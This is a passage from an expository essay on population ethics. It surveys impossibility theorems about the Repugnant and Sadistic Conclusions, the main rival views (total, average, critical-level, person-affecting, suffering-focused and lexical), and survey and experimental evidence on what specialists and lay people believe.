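The step from Crowded to Drabber fails, so there is no circle. On the two-number scale, slight losses take a person from (10, 0) to (10, −1), then to (10, −2), and so on, but never to (0, 2), the level of everyone in Drabber.

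The ranking nevertheless meets all five conditions as Arrhenius informally words them. Non-Elitism holds because if one person drops from (10, 0) to (10, −1) and one other person rises from (0, 1) to (10, −1), the total of higher goods goes up by 10, so the ranking counts the change as an improvement. General Non-Extreme Priority holds because one extra excellent life outweighs a slight improvement to a life in agony. Weak Quality Addition holds because excellent lives raise the total of higher goods, while lives in agony lower it, however many barely good lives come with them. The other two conditions hold because adding up welfare always satisfies them.

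Carlson proves that the same ranking is a counterexample to four of Arrhenius's six theorems (the first, fourth, fifth and sixth). The second and third theorems use Inequality Aversion, which the ranking violates. But a defender of the ranking can reject Inequality Aversion, because it no longer follows from Non-Elitism without Finite Fine-Grainedness. Carlson also points out that Inequality Aversion has little to do with inequality, since the ordinary total view satisfies it while being indifferent to how welfare is distributed.

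Love and autonomy seem to come in degrees, and two lives that differ only by a little autonomy presumably differ only slightly in welfare. If so, welfare has no such gaps and the theorems stand. Carlson answers that a very good life may need a combination of things, such as friendship, knowledge, freedom and the appreciation of beauty. Adding more pleasure to a life that contains only pleasure keeps improving it, but making it excellent requires adding something of a new kind, and that step may not be slight. He admits that the details need much work. He claims only, and rightly, that Finite Fine-Grainedness is too contentious to serve as a background assumption in a proof that no acceptable ranking exists.

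### Small risks instead of small losses

Elliott Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology* (2021) avoids the question about gaps between welfare levels by reworking Arrhenius's theorems to apply to rankings of prospects. A prospect is an alternative that could lead to different populations, each with a given probability. Decision-makers need to rank prospects because in practice nobody chooses between populations for certain. A government that makes childcare cheaper, or a couple who decide to have a child, can only change how probable various populations are. Since probabilities can change by amounts as small as we like, the reworked theorems don't need to assume that welfare can too.

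His version of the sixth theorem keeps Egalitarian Dominance, Weak Non-Sadism and Thomas's corrected form of Weak Quality Addition. It uses a finite list of welfare levels from terrible to excellent, and neighbouring levels may be far apart. The other two conditions now concern risk.

Risky Non-Elitism applies to any level on the list and any level c more than one step below it. For each such pair, there must be a small probability p and a number m such that adding p to one person's risk of dropping from the higher level to the next one down is made up for if m people rise from c to that next level. The same p and m must work whatever the person's initial risk and whoever else exists, provided that nobody else is below c or above the person's original level.

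Under Risky General Non-Extreme Priority, there are again a p and an m for each level. This time, giving m people excellent lives instead of lives barely worth living makes up for the extra risk to one person.

The probability p can be one divided by any whole number, so it can be as small as one likes. Thornley suggests 10⁻¹⁰⁰. If you had tossed a coin with that chance of heads a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, your chance of seeing even one head would still be below 10⁻⁷³. It is hard to believe that no number of other people's gains could outweigh such a small increase in one person's risk.

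The proof then adds the small risks together. Suppose, for simplicity, that p is one in a thousand and m is ten. One person has a life with autonomy. The next level down is a life with only mild pleasure, and 10,000 other people have slightly less pleasure than that. We raise the one person's risk of losing autonomy from zero to one in a thousand, and ten others gain a little pleasure. By Risky Non-Elitism, the result is at least as good. Then we raise the risk to two in a thousand, and ten more people gain. After a thousand steps, the one person is certain to lose autonomy and all 10,000 others have gained. By transitivity, this outcome is at least as good as the first one. So the original Non-Elitism holds between these two levels, despite the large gap between them. The same reasoning recovers General Non-Extreme Priority, and the rest of Arrhenius's proof then works unchanged. With p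 at 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the argument takes 10¹⁰⁰ steps and at least as many people, but the conditions set no limit on population size.

The two-number view violates Risky Non-Elitism. If losing autonomy means dropping from (10, 0) to (0, 2), an extra risk of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ lowers the expected total of higher goods by 10⁻⁹⁹, and no amount of mild pleasure makes up for that. The view therefore implies that one person should not run this extra risk even to give a trillion trillion people a little more pleasure each.

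When Thornley posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2021, Ben West objected in a comment that someone who thinks no number of oranges is worth one apple will presumably also prefer any chance of an apple to an orange. Thornley replied with a closer analogy. You can have either an apple and some bananas for certain, or a very slightly smaller chance of the apple together with a great many oranges, where oranges are better than bananas. For some numbers, the second offer seems better even to someone who would never trade an apple for oranges. A determined defender of lexical views can reject this intuition, but they now have to do so openly, whereas before 2021 they could say that they accepted every plausible condition on Arrhenius's list.

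Another commenter, Michael St. Jules, looked for a view that also escapes the new theorem. He kept the total of higher goods as a whole number and squeezed the total of lower goods, however large, into a range of length one. Under certainty this gives the same ranking as the two-number view, because a full unit of higher goods always outweighs anything in the squeezed range. But a tiny probability of losing a unit of higher goods is now only a small expected loss, which lower goods can make up for.

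The proposal still breaks Thornley's conditions, because they require a single risk p that works for every population. Suppose a population already has so many lower goods that its squeezed value is within 0.0001 of the top of the range. Further pleasure can then add less than 0.0001, so it can make up only for a risk smaller than that. In a population with even more pleasure, the limit is smaller again. Each population therefore has some risk that is small enough, but no single p works for all of them. St. Jules replied that informal statements of such conditions tend to leave this requirement out, that it may not be very intuitive, and that the proofs rely heavily on it. Thornley agreed, and compared it to the difference between Quantity and the Tradeoff Condition, which is what lets Theory X′ avoid the shortest of the theorems. There is still a way out of the 2021 theorem, although it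 is narrower than the one Carlson found. Anyone who takes it has to let the value of a small benefit to some people depend on how many unaffected people there are.

The economist Dean Spears also welcomed the paper for "sealing off that apparent leak", but objected to the word "satisfactory" in its title. He wrote that a satisfactory theory would be possible if population ethicists stopped assuming that it must avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Thornley agreed, and explained that the title was a play on Arrhenius's. In the post, though not in the paper, he says that the total view is as satisfactory as such rankings get, and that we should accept even the Very Repugnant Conclusion because every alternative is worse. Carlson considers accepting conclusions of this kind "a very implausible response", and would sooner deny Finite Fine-Grainedness. Thornley's theorem makes that denial harder to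 accept, but it can't show that the denial is worse than accepting the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

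## Which condition can be given up, and what does that cost?

The simplest response to the theorems is Spears's proposal that population ethicists stop trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Every other response gives up a different condition or assumption. People who favour one of these responses usually defend it mainly by arguing that the alternatives are worse, rather than that it is attractive.

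### Accepting the Repugnant Conclusion

Michael Huemer and Torbjörn Tännsjö defend the Repugnant Conclusion. A life barely worth living is still good for the person who lives it, so they think a ranking should count it as valuable. Tännsjö also distrusts our reaction to Z, because nobody has reliable intuitions about populations of trillions. We picture a drab crowd and fail to add up the value of each life in it. But this argument also counts against some conditions that lead to the Repugnant Conclusion. Quantity, for example, applies to populations of any size, and we can't picture most of those either.

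Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion for these reasons rejects Weak Quality Addition, and must therefore accept the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Another implication of the total view may be even harder to accept. Suppose a trillion people rise from level 99 to level 100 while a million new people live in agony at −100. The total goes up by a trillion and down by 100 million, so the total view ranks this as a large improvement. Knutsson (2024) discusses this objection, called Creating Hell to Please the Blissful, in *Answers in population ethics were published long ago*. He thinks introductions to the subject dwell on the Repugnant Conclusion because it is a comparatively weak objection to the total view, and pass over the stronger ones.

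Budolfson and Spears (2022), in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, defend the total view differently, by arguing that its rivals also imply the Repugnant Conclusion, so it can't count against the total view in particular. Parfit compared two populations with nobody else in existence. Budolfson and Spears add a base population of people who exist whichever option we choose. Real choices always have one, since billions of people have already lived.

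Suppose the base is 10 trillion people at level 1. If we add 10 billion people at level 100, the average rises to about 1.1. If we instead add 10 trillion people at level 2, it rises to 1.5. The average view therefore favours adding the vast number of lives barely worth living. Adding a million people at −100 along with those 10 trillion lowers the average by only about 0.000005, so the average view also implies a version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

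The general proof also covers rankings that don't use averages. For any population, Budolfson and Spears define an equivalent level, the level at which an equal population of the same size would be exactly as good. On the average and total views this is the average, but a ranking that favours equality would set it lower. Their main condition, Convergence in Equivalence, requires that if we keep adding people at some level to any population, its equivalent level approaches that level. They also assume that a larger, perfectly equal population is better than a smaller one if everyone in it has positive welfare and is better off than everyone in the smaller one. We can then choose a base population so large that adding the excellent lives barely changes its equivalent level. If we instead add enough lives slightly better than those in the base, the equivalent level moves almost all the way to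 theirs. The second result is larger and has a higher equivalent level, so it is better.

Sometimes the average view does worse than the total view. Suppose a trillion people exist at −10. Adding 10 billion people at 100 raises the average to about −8.9, while adding 200 billion people at zero raises it to about −8.3. The average view therefore favours adding the 200 billion, whose lives are neither worth living nor worth avoiding. The total view never ranks adding lives at zero above adding excellent ones.

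I think these proofs show less than Budolfson and Spears claim. Their version of the Repugnant Conclusion fixes the number of excellent lives first and then looks for a base population that makes them count for little. Arrhenius's Weak Quality Addition reverses the order, so we can add as many excellent lives as each background population requires. With 10 trillion people at level 1, adding a trillion at level 100 raises the average to 10, which no number of people at level 2 or 3 could do. The average view therefore meets Arrhenius's condition even though it implies Budolfson and Spears's conclusion. The economist Norihito Sakamoto (2024) adds in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* that the version with a base population isn't necessarily counterintuitive, and that the proofs rely on conditions that many acceptable rankings don't meet.

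Still, the proofs make it harder to treat the Repugnant Conclusion as a special defect of the total view. Budolfson and Spears, with 27 others, co-wrote a 2021 statement that a theory need not avoid it.

### Averages and critical levels

Someone who can't accept the Repugnant Conclusion could adopt the average view, which Michael Pressman defended in 2015. It avoids the conclusion when nobody exists outside the populations being compared, but it implies the Sadistic Conclusion, which Arrhenius named. With 100 people at level 80, adding ten people at −20 leaves an average of 70.9, while adding 100 people at 50 leaves only 65, so adding the ten people at −20 is better on the average view.

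The average view also makes the value of a new life depend on people whom that life doesn't affect. A couple who have a child with a welfare level of 50 improve the world only if the average for everyone who has ever lived is below 50, which depends partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived.

The critical-level view removes this dependence, which is the best argument for it. But it still implies the Sadistic Conclusion. With a critical level of 10, adding a million people in agony at −100 contributes −110 million, while adding 23 million people at level 5 contributes −115 million. For any amount of agony, adding some number of lives worth living would be worse, which violates Weak Non-Sadism.

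Every choice of critical level has an uncomfortable implication. If the critical level is 10, each person contributes their level minus 10, so 10 billion people at level 100 contribute 900 billion, and slightly more than 900 billion people at level 11 contribute more. Sakamoto calls this the weak repugnant conclusion. It sounds less bad the higher we set the critical level. But if we set it at 50, one person at level 50 contributes zero and a billion people at level 49 contribute −1 billion, so a world with only that one person counts as better than a world of a billion people who are almost as well off.

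Sakamoto proves that this dilemma affects more than one formula. He assumes independence, the condition that unaffected people make no difference to a comparison. If adding a life at some level c is neutral for one population, independence makes it neutral for every population. We can then add as many lives at c as we like to any population, however well off, without changing its value. Spreading the welfare equally makes things no worse, and if we add enough lives, everyone ends up as close to c as we like. So for any population, some larger one in which everyone is just above c is better. To avoid this, a theory has to give up independence, as the average view does, or hold that adding a life is never neutral.

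### A formula that avoids both conclusions

In a paper dated April 2024 that appeared online in January 2025, Sakamoto's main claim is that a ranking can avoid both the Repugnant and the Sadistic Conclusion while meeting the standard conditions of population economics. These are that it doesn't matter who has which welfare level, that a gain to one person with no loss to anyone else is an improvement, that moving welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one doesn't make things worse, and that small changes in welfare don't cause jumps in the ranking of populations (continuity).

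He first shows that if a continuous ranking avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, the number of people added at a welfare level of exactly zero cannot matter. With ten people already at level 100, avoiding the Sadistic Conclusion means that adding one person slightly above zero is at least as good as adding a million slightly below, and that adding a million slightly above is at least as good as adding one slightly below. As these levels approach zero, continuity implies that adding one person at zero is exactly as good as adding a million.

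Now suppose a large enough gain to the original ten, say from 100 to 1,000, could make up for adding one person at zero. Then ten people at 1,000 and one at zero are at least as good as ten people at 100, and so are ten people at 1,000 and a million at zero. If these million and ten people share the welfare equally, each gets about 0.01, which gives the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming a complete ranking.

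Sakamoto therefore drops the assumption that gains to everyone else can make up for adding a person at zero welfare, and proposes a formula that violates it. A population's value is the sum of two parts. The first grows with total welfare but never exceeds a fixed ceiling. The second is the geometric mean of everyone's welfare (multiply n levels together and take the nth root), and it is zero if anyone's welfare is zero or below. The ceiling blocks the Repugnant Conclusion, because beyond some point more lives barely worth living add almost nothing. The formula also avoids the Sadistic Conclusion, since adding a life below zero lowers total welfare and makes the geometric mean zero, while adding a life above zero does not lower the total or reduce the geometric mean to zero.

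Suppose the ceiling is 1 and the first part is T / (1 + T), where T is total welfare. Ten trillion people at level 100 have a value of about 101. If one more person is born with a life at exactly zero, the geometric mean drops to zero and the value falls below 1. One person living alone at level 1 has a value of 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. So the formula ranks one person with a life barely worth living above ten trillion people with excellent lives and one person with a neutral life.

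The formula also violates General Non-Extreme Priority. If one person in a large, otherwise well-off population is at 0, the geometric mean is 0. Raising that person to 1 restores it, and this outweighs giving any fixed number of others excellent lives instead of barely good ones.

Sakamoto's second ranking gives up continuity instead. It ranks populations first by their total negative welfare and uses the positive lives only to break ties, so a single life slightly below zero makes any paradise worse than it would otherwise be. He calls both results "unacceptable" and doubts that analysing axioms can settle how much loss to existing people is worth accepting for the sake of additional ones. He would test that with experiments. His paper shows that the two famous conclusions can be avoided together, but also that avoiding them isn't a sufficient test of a theory.

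### Counting only the people who exist anyway

Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone. Jan Narveson, whose 1967 article many people treat as the beginning of population ethics, read the utilitarian ideal as requiring that whoever exists be as happy as possible. On this reading, we have a reason to make people happy but no reason to create more happy people.

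Most people think that we have a strong reason not to create a child whose life would be worse than nothing, and that it would be wrong to create one who would live in constant agony. But they think we have no reason, or only a weak one, to create a child because its life would be good. Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry in 1981. Narveson explained the difference by who could complain. If we create a miserable child, that child can justifiably complain, but if we don't create a happy child, nobody exists to complain. Timothy Sprigge replied that the happy child would have as much reason to be grateful as the miserable child has to complain, and Narveson doesn't explain why only complaints should count.

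Parfit's non-identity problem shows what we must give up to accept these views. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose life would be at level 40, or wait a few months and have a different child whose life would be at level 80. If she conceives now, the child can't complain, since a life at 40 is worth living and the alternative for that child was never to exist. A strict person-affecting view therefore can't rank waiting as better. For the same reason, it can't rank a generation of a billion people at 80 above a generation of a billion different people at 40. This violates Egalitarian Dominance, the condition in Arrhenius's theorems that seemed hardest to doubt.

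The Asymmetry has another problem, which Nils Holtug pointed out. Imagine that the last people on Earth can either have no children or begin a new population of billions, nearly all of them very happy and a few miserable. If the miserable lives count against the new population and the happy ones count for nothing, it is better that humanity ends. Holtug proposed a weaker asymmetry, on which misery counts for more than an equal amount of happiness but enough happiness can outweigh it. This avoids the bad result, but if each good life adds some fixed value, however small, the Repugnant Conclusion returns. Thomas has described a middle position, on which good lives can make up for bad ones but add nothing beyond that. The happy billions can then cancel the misery of the few, but the new population can at best be no worse than an empty planet.

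It is also hard to say what "neutral" means. Suppose that adding a person at welfare level 50 leaves a population exactly as good as before, and that adding the same person at 80 does too. Then the two enlarged populations are equally good. But they differ only in that one person is better off in the second, so the second must be better. If creating good lives is neutral at more than one level, "neutral" can't mean "equally good".

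### Leaving some populations unranked

One remedy is to say that the enlarged population is neither better nor worse than the original, nor equally good. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also developed a version of the critical-level view that replaces the single level with a range. One population is better than another only if it is better at every critical level in the range. If the range runs from 0 to 20, adding a person at welfare level 50 makes the population better, adding one at −5 makes it worse, and adding one at 15 does neither.

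This view seems to avoid both the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion. A vast population at level 1 is better than 10 billion people at level 100 if the critical level is 0, but worse if it is 20, so the view doesn't rank it as better. The view also doesn't rank adding one person at −20 above adding 100 people at level 5, or the reverse. At a critical level of 0, the 100 people contribute 500 and the one person contributes −20, while at 20 they contribute −1,500 and −40.

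But most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion believe that the 10 billion excellent lives are *better*, and this view doesn't agree. If the range starts at 5 instead of 0, lives at level 1 or 2 count against a population at every level in the range, and the excellent lives come out better. But adding 100 people at level 2 then contributes −300 at a critical level of 5 and −1,800 at 20, while adding one person at −20 contributes only −25 and −40. Adding the life in misery is therefore better than adding the 100 people at every level in the range, which is the Sadistic Conclusion without qualification.

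Giving up a complete ranking doesn't avoid the theorems either, because Arrhenius's 1999 and 2011 results don't assume one. Weak Non-Sadism requires that adding the good lives be *at least as good* as adding some amount of agony, and being "not comparable" doesn't satisfy that. An incomplete view with a range from 0 to 20 violates both Weak Non-Sadism and Weak Quality Addition.

It also has a problem of its own, because a neutral addition can cancel a real loss. Suppose an existing person loses 10 levels of welfare and we add someone at level 15. The loss alone makes things worse, and the addition alone is supposed to be neither good nor bad. Together, the changes contribute +5 at a critical level of 0 and −15 at a critical level of 20, so the view no longer ranks the outcome as worse than the original. This is a strange result for a theory meant to capture the idea that extra people don't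 matter much, since enough extra people in the neutral range could prevent it from condemning almost any harm.

### Giving up transitivity

The three beliefs in the Mere Addition Paradox conflict only if "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels argue that it isn't. Some of their examples involve a single person. A year of agony seems less bad than two years of slightly milder pain, which seem less bad than four years of pain that is milder again, and so on. After enough steps we reach centuries of a faint ache, and many people would rather have that than the year of agony. If all these comparisons are right, "better than" isn't transitive.

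Temkin suggests this could be true because different considerations may be relevant to different comparisons. Suppose that when we compare two outcomes, we should care about the people who would exist in both, and consider the others only to avoid harming them. In Parfit's paradox, the ten original people are at 100 in both A and A+, and the ten extra people in A+ have good lives, so A+ isn't worse than A. All twenty people exist in both A+ and B, so all twenty count, and B is better. When we compare A with B, only the original ten count, and they fall from 100 to 80, so B is worse. All three beliefs follow from this one principle, because who counts depends on the comparison.

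Without transitivity, a ranking can run in a circle. Suppose the original ten people rise to 101 in A+, so that A+ is better than A and not merely no worse. B is still better than A+, and A is still better than B. If each move lowers everyone's welfare by a tenth of a level, people can go from A to A+ to B and back to A by a series of apparent improvements and end with the original ten at 99.7. If all three outcomes are available at once, each is worse than one of the others. A defender can say that people should look ahead and refuse the first move, but then the defender needs a reason for refusing it that isn't about which outcome is better.

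Giving up transitivity also doesn't guarantee an escape from repugnant results. Budolfson and Spears prove that some non-transitive rankings, and some person-affecting ones, imply an extended version of the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

### Giving priority to suffering

Knutsson denies that the theorems present a problem. In his view, Hermann Vetter, Clark Wolf, David Benatar and Christoph Fehige had largely given the right answers by the late 1990s. Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to rank outcomes with equal misery. Fehige argues that creating a person and satisfying all their preferences is only as good as never creating them. He compares this to a barrel filled to the rim, which can be made less full but not fuller. A life with one frustrated preference is therefore slightly worse than no life.

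Knutsson rejects a condition in each of Arrhenius's six theorems. In the first, he rejects Quantity. In the second, he rejects Dominance Addition, because he denies that there is any positive welfare to add. In the third, he rejects Non-Extreme Priority, and in the fourth, fifth and sixth, he rejects the general form of the same condition. He thinks that no improvement in happy people's lives could justify making a miserable person's life worse, and he finds Condition δ even less plausible.

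This response is consistent, and someone who rejects a theorem's conditions has no reason to worry about the theorem. General Non-Extreme Priority is also reasonable to question. Arrhenius himself noted that people inclined to give priority to suffering might find its implications bothersome. But one can reject the condition without going as far as Knutsson does, for instance by holding that excellent lives can compensate for mild suffering but never for agony.

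Knutsson states openly that, on his own position, the best possible population is an empty one. On this view, ten billion people at level 100, one of whom has a painful afternoon, are worse than no people at all. Vetter wrote in 1971 that if humanity died out, all its suffering would end, which no other human effort could achieve. Most philosophers treat such implications as a reason to reject a theory. Knutsson replies that they are only reporting a common judgement, and that nobody has shown that a theory must make having children permissible. He suspects that the field's sense of what is plausible reflects who joins it, since people who think population ethics is solved have little reason to write about it. This suspicion is reasonable, though he doesn't measure the effect.

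A ranking that counts only suffering still has to weigh how badly people suffer against how many do. If we add up the suffering, a population of two trillion people at −1, whose lives are only slightly worse than nothing, is worse than one of 10 billion people in agony at −100. This is the negative counterpart of the Repugnant Conclusion. Knutsson finds this kind of trade-off tolerable, though it isn't his own view, and he thinks that theories limiting it are also reasonable. A limit raises the same question about chains of small steps that arises for lexical views of happiness.

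### Doubting the intuitions themselves

A theorist who is unwilling to reject any of the conditions could conclude that something is wrong with how we form moral beliefs. Arrhenius (2009), in *Population ethics*, leaves three options: reject a deeply held intuition, accept moral scepticism, or rethink how ethical theories are justified.

The argument for scepticism is that people have examined the conditions in the theorems as carefully as anyone examines moral beliefs, yet at least one condition is false. If careful reflection can go wrong here, it may be unreliable everywhere. In *Impossible Ethics*, Moberger (2024) tests this argument by comparing it with two other cases. If someone proved that 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4 were inconsistent, we would have good reason to distrust all our arithmetic. In a lottery with a trillion tickets and one winner, however, it is reasonable to believe of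 each ticket that it will lose. These beliefs can't all be true, but only one is false, so we are still extremely reliable at picking losing tickets.

The difference, Moberger argues, is that we take our reasons for believing that 2 + 2 = 4 to be conclusive, whereas we know from the beginning that any ticket might win. He thinks the conditions in the theorems are more like the lottery tickets. Many informed people defend the total view, which violates Quality Addition, so nobody should have been certain of that condition in the first place. The conditions also apply to every possible population, so one of them might be nearly true, as Newton's mechanics is, and fail only in remote cases. Such a failure would be no reason to doubt that Sweden's population is better off today than during the Black Death in 1350.

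He also points out that the argument would prove too much. Peter van Inwagen presents the problem of free will as five plausible claims that can't all be true, yet philosophers who work on it don't conclude that they know nothing. A related suggestion is that inconsistency matters less if moral judgements express attitudes and don't describe facts. Moberger replies that it would be convenient to worry less, but that this is no evidence that moral judgements express attitudes.

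This answer to the sceptic seems right to me, but it gives no help in choosing which condition to reject.

The last option is to change what we expect of a moral theory. Moral particularists, such as Jonathan Dancy, hold that what matters in one situation may not matter in the same way in another, so no set of general principles can capture our moral judgements. Moberger notes that on this view we should expect impossibility theorems. A particularist can keep judgements about specific populations and give up every universal condition. But a population axiology was appealing because it would extend our judgements to cases where we have none or distrust the ones we have, and a particularist has no general ranking to offer for those cases.

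### Views and their prices

The table lists what each response gives up and the implication its critics find hardest to accept. For views that break several conditions, it lists only the one that matters most here.

| View | What it gives up | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | Weak Quality Addition | Agony for any number of people is worth it if enough others have lives barely worth living |
| Average view | Weak Non-Sadism | Adding ten lives at −20 can be better than adding 100 lives at 50 |
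| Critical-level view | Weak Non-Sadism | Adding a million lives in agony can be better than adding 23 million lives worth living |
| Sakamoto's formula | The claim that gains to others can make up for adding one life at zero | One neutral life makes a paradise worse than a single drab life |
| Strict person-affecting views | Egalitarian Dominance, when different people would exist | A generation at 80 is no better than a different generation at 40 |
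| The Asymmetry | The value of creating good lives | A few miserable lives can make the end of humanity better than billions of happy ones |
| Critical-range views | Completeness, and with it Weak Non-Sadism or Weak Quality Addition | Adding people in the neutral range can hide real losses |
| Non-transitive views | Transitivity | For every available option there can be a better one |
| Suffering-focused views | General Non-Extreme Priority | An empty world is the best one |
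| Lexical views | Finite Fine-Grainedness, and Thornley's conditions about small risks | No amount of mild pleasure for others justifies the tiniest risk to one person's higher goods |
| Moral scepticism | Trust in considered moral beliefs | Doubt spreads to moral judgements that the theorems don't touch |
| Particularism | Universal conditions | No general ranking of populations |

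## What has been settled, and is ruling out combinations progress?

It is hard to find out how many specialists hold each of the views in that table. David Bourget and David Chalmers polled philosophers at 99 leading departments in 2009, and Chalmers lists all thirty questions with the results in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* None of the questions is about population ethics. The closest is about normative ethics in general. On that question, 26% of respondents favoured deontology, 24% consequentialism and 18% virtue ethics, while 32% gave some other answer. We can't infer from this how many philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, let alone the Very Repugnant Conclusion.

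### What 29 specialists agree on

*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), published in *Utilitas*, is a better record of agreement. It sets out three claims that all 29 signatories accept. The signatories are mostly philosophers and economists. They include John Broome, Hilary Greaves, Marc Fleurbaey, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, as well as Torbjörn Tännsjö, who has long defended the Repugnant Conclusion, and Yew-Kwang Ng, whose 1989 proof started the series of theorems.

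The signatories claim, first, that a theory is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. Second, they claim that we have no reason to doubt that ethics exists or is coherent merely because many plausible principles imply that conclusion. Third, they claim that a theory's other properties matter and may prove decisive. They neither endorse nor oppose the Repugnant Conclusion, and they leave open whether avoiding it counts in a theory's favour.

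They also disagree about why the three claims are true. Each signatory accepts at least one of five arguments, and some reject one or more of the others:

- Our revulsion may be unreliable. Nobody can picture such numbers, and we may be imagining ourselves among the ten billion with excellent lives.
- The impossibility theorems may be strong arguments that the Repugnant Conclusion is true.
- Populations that large may never be possible, so a theory that implies the conclusion may never recommend anything repugnant in practice.
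- "A life barely worth living" may have no meaning until we have already ranked populations, in which case the conclusion is ill-defined.
- On a person-affecting view, the vast population may be no worse than the small one if the two contain different people and its members could not have had better lives.

It would be hard to hold all five at once. For example, someone who thinks the theorems show that the conclusion is true can't also think it has no clear meaning. So the signatories agree on a verdict about one test for theories but share very little of the reasoning behind it.

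The statement also records only the views of people who chose to sign it, so it is not a survey. Arrhenius, Carlson and Thomas are not on the list, which may mean that they disagreed or only that nobody asked them. Moberger reads the statement as a rejection of Quality Addition, the condition in the 1999 theorem that favours adding excellent lives. That goes a little too far, because a signatory could think Quality Addition is probably true and still object to requiring every acceptable theory to satisfy it.

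Zuber and colleagues end with a late remark by Parfit, who called his own earlier reasoning a "mistake" because we can't reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible. They concede that he might never have accepted their three claims. His remark also doesn't favour the total view in particular, since a defender of the critical-level view can use it just as well against objections to the Sadistic Conclusion.

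### What people outside the field think

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues ran nine online experiments with American participants for *Population ethical intuitions* (2022). The abstract gives a total of 5,776 people, but the nine samples add up to 4,776. The analysis included the 4,191 who passed the checks.

In the first three experiments, participants said what share of a population of 1,000 would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. When the happy people felt as if they were falling in love and the unhappy ones as if they were being tortured, the average answer was about 76%. People may think that torture is more intense than love, so a later version used mild feelings and told participants that the good and bad ones were equally strong. The average fell to 62%, and the most common answer was 51%. Many people therefore give suffering some extra weight, but a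 large minority give it none.

Two further experiments tested the Asymmetry between creating miserable people and creating happy ones. Participants imagined a world of one million people at level zero and rated the effect of adding one person, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 meaning no change. The average rating was 5.06 for adding someone at +100 and 3.08 for adding someone at −100. These ratings are about equally far from 4, so these participants didn't share the Asymmetry. In the second experiment, participants could also answer "this question doesn't make sense to me", and fewer than 2% did.

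The last four experiments set total welfare against average welfare. In one, participants compared 1,000 people at level 100 with a larger population at a lower level. Half were told to go with their first reaction and half to think long and hard. They rated the populations from 1 (the smaller is definitely better) to 7 (the larger is definitely better), with 4 meaning equally good.

| Larger population | First reaction | After reflection |
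|---|---|---|
| 100,000 at level 90 | 4.79 | 5.04 |
| 100,000 at level 70 | 3.51 | 4.21 |
| 100,000 at level 50 | 2.71 | 3.28 |
| 1 million at level 50 | 2.87 | 3.49 |
| 1 billion at level 50 | 2.91 | 3.55 |

A billion people at level 50 have 500,000 times the total welfare of the small population, but participants still leaned towards the small one. Caviola and colleagues think it likely that people would also reject a vast population at level 1, as Parfit supposed. But no population in the experiment was below level 50, so they didn't test this.

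Caviola and colleagues also excluded 159 of the 622 people they recruited for this experiment, for giving a wrong answer about what level zero meant. Of these, 96 thought that a person at zero would be extremely unhappy, although they had read the definition a few minutes before. The pattern of results was the same with everyone included. But the mistake supports Michael Huemer's suspicion, shared by some of the 29 signatories, that people who recoil from lives "barely worth living" are often thinking of bad lives.

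The final experiment was a version of mere addition. One civilisation had 1,000 people at level 100. The other had the same 1,000 plus another 1,000 living so far away that the two groups would never meet. When the extra people were at level 10, participants on average preferred the world without them, even after reflection (3.39 on the seven-point scale). They leaned towards adding people only when the extra people were at level 90. Other participants saw the same choice with every level negative, which is much like Parfit's choice between two hells. On average, they thought a world of 1,000 people at −100 would be better with another 1,000 at −90.

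Caviola and colleagues then asked the same participants whether, in general, it is good or bad for people to come into existence who are less happy, or less unhappy, than the current average. On average, participants thought it good if the new people were happy and bad if they were unhappy, which conflicts with how they had leaned in the concrete cases. Some 27% of participants in the happy condition and 35% in the unhappy condition followed the total view on the general question but the average view in the concrete cases. So the conflict between principles that the theorems identify also appears in individual people's judgements, made minutes apart.

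Lay opinion therefore can't break the tie. Reflection moved answers towards the total view, but in the mere-addition experiment the average for happy populations rose only from 3.33 to 3.91, just short of indifference. David Reinstein, summarising two evaluations of the paper that the Unjournal commissioned, called it a strong start that needs follow-up work before anyone is reasonably confident about what people in general believe.

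### What one theorem excludes

The impossibility theorems are the one part of population ethics that nearly everyone accepts, at least once the proofs have been repaired. The 1999 theorem, in the version Moberger discusses, illustrates how much they settle. It has five conditions: Egalitarian Dominance, Inequality Aversion, Non-Extreme Priority, Quality Addition and Non-Sadism, which rules out the Sadistic Conclusion. A person can accept or reject each condition, so there are 32 possible combinations. The theorem excludes only accepting all five, which leaves 31 combinations.

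Five of the 31 combinations reject exactly one condition, and Arrhenius found a theory for each. The other 26 reject two or more, and some of these have theories too. One example is a critical-level view with the level at −10, so that adding any life better than −10 improves the world. Nobody would defend this view, but it is consistent. It violates Quality Addition because it lets enough lives at level 1 outweigh any number of excellent ones, and it violates Non-Sadism because it ranks adding a hundred people at −5 above adding one person at 5.

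Excluding one pattern in 32 matters more than it sounds, because the patterns are not equally attractive and most people would start with the excluded one.

The theorem guarantees that at least one of its five conditions is false, so a person's average confidence in them can't be higher than 80%. This is because the number of false conditions a person should expect is the sum of the probabilities they give to each one being false, and that sum now has to be at least 1. For someone who is 95% sure of each condition, it is only 0.25, so they have to lower their confidence in at least some of them.

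This limit rises with the length of the list. With the three beliefs in Parfit's original paradox, average confidence can be at most 67%. With Moberger's lottery of a trillion tickets, it can be almost 100%, which is why it is harmless to believe of each ticket that it will lose. So when Arrhenius replaced one doubtful condition with two or three that are harder to doubt, the new theorem also required a smaller average drop in confidence. Background assumptions count towards the length too. The 2011 theorem needs transitivity and Finite Fine-Grainedness in addition to its five conditions, which makes seven claims and a limit of about 86%. Someone who follows Carlson and has a 60% doubt about Finite Fine-Grainedness already has most of the doubt that the theorem requires, and can keep a good deal of confidence in the other six claims.

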